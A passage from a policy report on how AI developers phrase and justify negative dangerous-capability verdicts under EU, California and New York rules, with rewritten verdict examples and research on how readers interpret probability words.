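By that measure, much outside testing has been rushed, including the US government's biology tests of Opus 4.6 and METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An evaluator with ready-made tests may need less time than one who has to design them, so a shorter period isn't always too short. A developer should still explain why the time allowed was long enough.

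#### When a verdict needs revising

Under the Code, a developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification for its verdict, such as further training, new tools, a larger computing budget or better methods of testing. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless, for instance, the model hasn't changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month. These rules would address much of the problem that "does not cross" has no end date, although only the AI Office is sure to see the full update.

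The Code's version of a "not applicable" verdict lets a developer skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase it. This is stricter than requiring the two models to perform about equally well, because the developer must also consider new ways of causing harm and allow for measurement error.

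The weak point is the choice of reference model, which must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the EU published the chapter. An older model can therefore qualify without a full assessment under the Code, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Saturated benchmarks make this worse because they can hide a new model's gains.

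#### What the public gets

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. A developer has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must include a high-level description of the results. A developer could plausibly meet that requirement with a sentence such as "the model does not reach our threshold for biological weapons" and a few lines about its tests, and give the detailed reasons only to the AI Office.

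Whether this is good enough depends on how well the AI Office examines what it receives. The office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and employees of AI companies can report possible violations through a secure channel. Those employees may know about doubts over a verdict that the company left out of its report, so the channel could bring them to light.

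### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, disclose the results and describe the role of any outside evaluators, according to Mondaq's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)*. They can do this in a system card, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

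None of these duties requires a developer to justify its conclusion or state how uncertain it is. A system card that named the tests, gave the verdict and described the evaluators' role would probably comply, even if readers could not tell how the tests led to the verdict. Under California Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the best practice in their industry. A standard such as STREAM could help to define that practice, but a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

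The stronger provision for verdicts bans a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that tested a model properly but turned out to be wrong should face little legal risk. The risk would be greater for a company that wrote "does not cross" when its own staff had concluded that they couldn't tell.

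Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard intermediate cases could be to judge. The public statement that AI was "not yet" doubling the speed of the company's research matched its central estimate but left out the doubt in the private version. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that omission made the statement misleading, and a court would also have to decide whether the statement was about catastrophic risk.

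The ban gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague verdicts if the company has no duty to explain them, because a flat negative is much easier to prove false than "we cannot rule it out". A duty to give reasons, as in the EU Code, would reduce this incentive because the company would have to describe its evidence whichever wording it chose.

The effect is probably modest, because the penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue. Section 22757.15 of the same code caps it at $1 million per violation for large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk might cost it more than the fine.

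### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the act into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

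As in California, the largest developers have the most extensive duties, including publishing a safety framework and following it, according to Davis Polk. The duty to follow the framework gives its wording some legal weight. If a company has promised to apply stronger safeguards whenever it can't show that a model is below a threshold, a poorly supported negative verdict could put it in breach of its own framework. A breach is much harder to prove if the company promised only to consider the evidence, so the duty may also discourage precise promises.

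*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. That difference doesn't affect what a verdict must contain. Because the two laws match closely, a bare negative with a short summary that satisfies California's law will probably satisfy New York's too.

New York's requirements could still become stricter, because the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules under the Act and could ask for the evidence behind a verdict. If it also required developers to name the result that would have changed their conclusion, a developer that had decided on one could comply in a few sentences.

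California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single format for internal-use reports that would suit California, New York and the EU. Such reports matter for verdicts on automated AI research because a company could benefit from a model's research abilities for months before releasing it.

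### Guidance from industry and evaluators

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides information about biological safety tests into three levels of disclosure. The public level includes the main findings, public benchmark results and a study's limitations. Complete threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results go to trusted networks. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay private.

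Under STREAM, a developer publishes the argument that connects its results to its conclusion and removes only the sensitive details, whereas much of that argument may belong in the restricted level of the Forum's tiers. The appropriate level for several items, including the interpretation, may also depend on the results. That makes sense if an alarming result would show attackers what to try, but the public could then see the full reasoning behind reassuring verdicts more often than behind worrying ones, and so get too favourable an impression of how developers reach them.

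Other guidance concerns the conditions of testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues describe Audit Cards, a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues to record the computing resources and data that evaluators could use and whether anyone independently reviewed their work. From a card, a reader could tell whether a model failed because of its own limits or because the testers had too little access. The card would not specify how low a score must be to support a negative verdict.

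Independent evaluators have begun to adopt their own standards. In mid-2026, SecureBio published principles for its assessments that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Five Things* reports that the principles include keeping some test questions in reserve and planting markers that reveal whether a test has leaked into a model's training data. A leak usually raises scores, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than a mistaken negative. Reserved questions also help compare models, because developers can't train specifically for them.

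SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 opens with a brief statement of the basic facts. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions, it had access for about a week (2 to 9 April 2026), and OpenAI had switched off the filters on biological content. Readers therefore know that those filters did not lower the scores. SecureBio found that the model exceeded all the expert human scores on its question-based tests, but called the strong results on longer practical tasks "less conclusive".

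## Draft wording for a negative verdict

A developer can publish everything that STREAM asks for and still leave readers to assemble the verdict themselves. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines the CB-2 threshold on page 15, announces the verdict on page 16, reports the experts' ratings on page 19 and explains on page 32 why its confidence is lower than it might have been. A complete verdict would state all of the following together:

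1. who the developer is worried about, what they want to do, and how far they would get without the model
2. which version of the model the testers used, and which safeguards were on
3. how hard the testers tried to draw out its full ability, including tools, prompts, tokens, attempts and time
4. which tests could still have led to a different verdict, and what result would have done so
5. the result, with its margin of error
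6. what the result excludes and what it leaves open
7. how likely the developer thinks it is that the verdict is wrong, and how good the evidence for that estimate is
8. what new evidence, or what date, would reopen the question

Most of this overlaps with McCaslin and colleagues' criteria, but the list of tests needs particular care. If a developer ran ten tests and eight were saturated, only two could have changed the verdict, so listing all ten makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

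*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a similar list and emphasises the comparison behind each result. One of its examples is OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, which rated the model's persuasive ability "Medium". Only the model's text had reached that level, and only "marginally", while its voice was rated low. The one-word label is easier to remember and repeat than either detail.

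### Anthropic's CB-2 verdict, rewritten

The version below uses only facts from the Mythos 5.1 card. Bold type marks information that a complete verdict would need but the card lacks.

> Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. We judge that it cannot replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic harm. We hold this judgment with some uncertainty. **(Gap 1: how likely it is that we are wrong.)**
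>
> Our main evidence comes from people who used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios. They generally worked with an earlier version, which had no harmlessness safeguards but still refused occasionally. They had extended thinking, web search and research tools. **(Gap 2: how many experts took part, and for how long.)** The earlier version may have had more pronounced weaknesses than the one we are releasing. **(Gap 3: how large the difference is.)**
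>
> On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. **(Gap 4: which ratings would have led us to the opposite verdict.)** Our two automated tests do not support the verdict, since the model exceeded a benchmark for notable capability on both.
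>
> The model rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. Better prompts and supporting software reduced its weaknesses somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort.
>
> The verdict does not exclude substantial help to people who are already experts. **(Gap 5: whether the model could replace a specialist in any single field.)** We will cover the model in our regular risk reports. **(Gap 6: what evidence, or what date, would make us reconsider.)**

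Anthropic could probably fill four of the six gaps without more testing. It knows how many experts it invited, it could ask them about single fields, and it could choose a probability and a date for review. Filling the third gap would require new tests. Anthropic can no longer fill the fourth for this model, because a cut-off chosen after seeing the ratings would prove little. It could set a cut-off for the next model.

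The rewrite also includes the finding that the weaknesses remained despite persistent attempts to prompt around them. This helps Anthropic's case because it addresses the concern that elicitation was weak. Anthropic mentions it only in the detailed conclusions, not in its summary of the verdict.

### Samadi's three versions

*Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, May 2026) rewrites two paragraphs from Anthropic's February risk report for policy specialists, for the general public and for the person in charge of a company's safety documents. In the original, Anthropic first stated the rule that models about as capable as Claude Opus 4, or more capable, get ASL-3 safeguards, then admitted significant uncertainty about how dangerous those models really were.

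Samadi's main complaint was that the rule and the uncertainty were not clearly connected. A reader could mistake ASL-3 for a measurement of danger, when it was a precaution based on imperfect tests. The version for policy specialists therefore calls it "a safeguard classification made under uncertainty". The public version describes ASL-3 as stronger safeguards and warns that the tests "do not measure real-world danger directly".

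These changes do make the wording clearer, but the policy and public versions still leave the uncertainty until the second paragraph, where a hurried reader may miss it. Only the version for the documentation lead opens with it. All three leave the uncertainty as vague as Anthropic did. Samadi was careful not to make any stronger claim and had no further facts to add. METR could be more specific when it corrected Anthropic's sentence about the staff survey, because it had seen the form and knew how Anthropic had followed up.

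### Two fixed vocabularies

The most serious gap in the CB-2 verdict is that it gives no probability, so "some uncertainty" could mean a 2% chance of error or a 30% one. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have the same problem, and both have adopted fixed terms for levels of probability.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to use them. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good and consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. The two can differ widely, as when we have very high confidence that a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads.

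American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, issued by ODNI, the office that oversees them. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress demanded better statements of uncertainty after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which had used confidence terms without explaining them.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
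|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Not used |
| Almost no chance | Not used | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain, or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |

A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. An AI developer that borrowed either set of terms would therefore have to print the numbers too, and would also have to decide which probability band is low enough to rule out a capability. "Almost no chance" on the American scale includes a 4% chance, which may be too high when the capability is help with a weapon of mass destruction.

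Some of the rules for using these terms would improve AI verdicts as much as the terms themselves. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. They also suggest that team members each write down an estimate before discussing it, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. It also tells analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would change a judgment, which is the last part of a complete verdict.

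The two systems differ on what to do when evidence is poor. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors describe it in those terms and give no probability. Ratings from three chemists as far apart as 3, 3 and 0 might well fall into that category. ODNI expects analysts to state a likelihood for major judgments anyway and to explain the weaknesses in the evidence. ODNI's approach suits AI developers better, because a company that releases a model has acted as if the chance of error were acceptably small and should be able to say roughly how small it thinks that chance is.

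But a word list doesn't guarantee consistent use. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes complaints that authors had applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear.

### How readers turn the words into numbers

Several experiments have tested whether readers understand these terms as writers intend. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

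The volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range 53% of the time when the sentence included no numbers, and 41% of the time when it did. The IPCC uses "very unlikely", a phrase especially relevant to negative verdicts, to mean less than 10%, but the median reader took it to mean 33% without the numbers and 17% with them.

A larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words brought their readings closer to the intended meaning. Budescu also recommends changing the ranges to match how people naturally use the words.

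*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American terms on 924 people, mostly Australians. Each person read eight statements from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the authors meant. The study then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official range.

That measure was rather harsh because it penalised readers for being more precise than the official range. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed the data without this penalty in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*.

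| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, reanalysis | Best estimate within the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up showing the numbers | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Words with the numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Numbers in brackets worked best on every measure. The link did little, partly because only 47% of the people who had it opened the table. Readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the terms a negative verdict would tend to use, than about "likely" and "very likely". *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) also found, in a separate experiment with 1,202 people, that numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone.

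None of these experiments tested "cannot rule out" or "does not cross", and none used statements about AI. People might read a company's statement about its own product differently from a climate report. Still, the results agree across two subjects and many languages, so it would be surprising if everyone understood "some uncertainty".

The 2009 experiment also suggests that describing an event vaguely can change how people interpret its stated probability. Volunteers took "likely" to mean a higher probability when it described the "most extreme" hot and cold nights than when it described a definite rise in sea level, though the two statements also differed in other ways. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining the event as precisely as possible, which for an AI verdict means defining what the attacker would achieve with the model.

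### Three illustrations

The next three verdicts are invented. All three concern whether a model, working without human help and with five attempts at each target, can break into at least a quarter of company networks whose staff watch for intruders. The imaginary developer first tests models on 60 simulated networks that nobody is watching, which makes them easier to break into. It has registered in advance that it will rule out the ability only if the whole 95% interval falls below 25%.

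**Illustration: a clear negative**

> We rule out that Model A can break into a quarter of guarded company networks without human help. We put the chance that it can at less than 1%. A helpful-only version of the model, with 20 million tokens per attempt, broke into none of 60 unguarded networks (95% interval: 0% to 6%) and never got past the second of eight steps. Security staff with two years' experience broke into 52 of the 60. The model may still help a skilled attacker with individual steps. We have high confidence in the estimate because an outside team repeated the test and got the same result. We will reassess by 1 June 2027, or sooner if anyone gets the model past the fourth step.

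**Illustration: an inconclusive result**

> Our test of Model B on unguarded networks was inconclusive. The helpful-only version broke into 14 of 60 (23%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 35%), so we cannot tell whether it could break into a quarter of guarded ones. More attempts at the same networks would not resolve this. We are now testing the model on guarded networks and expect results on 15 March. We will not give a probability or release the model before then.

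**Illustration: a non-rule-out**

> After all our planned tests, we cannot rule out that Model C can break into a quarter of guarded company networks without human help. Its helpful-only version broke into 2 of 10 guarded networks (20%, 95% interval 6% to 51%). Our six assessors put the chance that Model C has this ability at between 30% and 70%. We could rule it out for Model A, which failed even on unguarded networks. We are applying the safeguards meant for models with this ability, although we have not found that Model C has it. We will test Model C on 50 more guarded networks by 1 September and publish a new verdict, whatever the result.

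The second illustration concerns a single test, and the third sums up all the evidence. The Mythos 5.1 card contains a real inconclusive finding whose wording is worth copying. In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated, not human. Readers can infer from those two reasons what a better test would look like.

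### Precision, length and cost

Numbers can make an opinion look like a measurement. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit worried about this when their director, Barnes, had them add figures to their reports from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts got used to the numbers and that, according to Barnes, the practice drew more attention to their judgments. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had tried percentages in two of its main product lines as early as January 1976, according to the CIA.

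A range addresses the worry better than a vague word does. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower estimates, so people notice how much precision an author claims. A developer with weak evidence can write "between 2% and 20%", or publish the spread of its assessors' opinions as in the third illustration. If it thinks even that would be too precise, it should explain why it is still confident enough to write "does not cross".

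A more practical difficulty is that the rewritten CB-2 verdict is more than twice as long as Anthropic's original paragraph, though that paragraph states its conclusion twice. If fewer than half the readers in an experiment open a table they were asked to use, few journalists will look for a qualification 16 pages after the verdict. The first two sentences of the verdict should therefore give the actor, the task and the probability, and make sense on their own. Everything else can follow in a fixed order for readers who want to check it.

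Fixed phrases can also become boilerplate. ODNI tells analysts to avoid boilerplate by explaining how a judgment differs from the previous one and why it changed. An AI developer could do the same by comparing each verdict with the one on its previous model. Specific numbers and conditions also help, because a reader who sees the same 1–5% estimate in four successive reports while test scores rise can ask why the estimate hasn't changed.

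The hardest objection to answer is that candour may cost a company money. In two experiments, one on the probabilities of abstract events and one in which academics described research findings to government policymakers, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people used words strategically when they had an incentive to persuade. A company that wants to release a model has such an incentive, and a phrase like "some uncertainty" lets it sound reassuring without stating anything false. Developers are therefore unlikely to adopt numbers just because readers would understand them better.

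The effect on a company's credibility is less clear. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested forecasts that gave an event a low probability. Forecasters who used numbers were seen as more credible than those who used words if the forecast proved wrong, but less credible if it proved right. A negative verdict is a forecast of this kind, so a developer that prints "3%" instead of words might lose some credibility if the model turns out to be harmless and keep some if it does not.

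Lawyers may fear that a published estimate of 3% would be used against the company after an attack, but under California's law, a flat denial that staff had privately doubted could be riskier. The commercial risk is harder to avoid, because customers may prefer a rival that writes "does not cross" about an equally dangerous model. Companies could reduce that risk by agreeing to publish such estimates together, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum.
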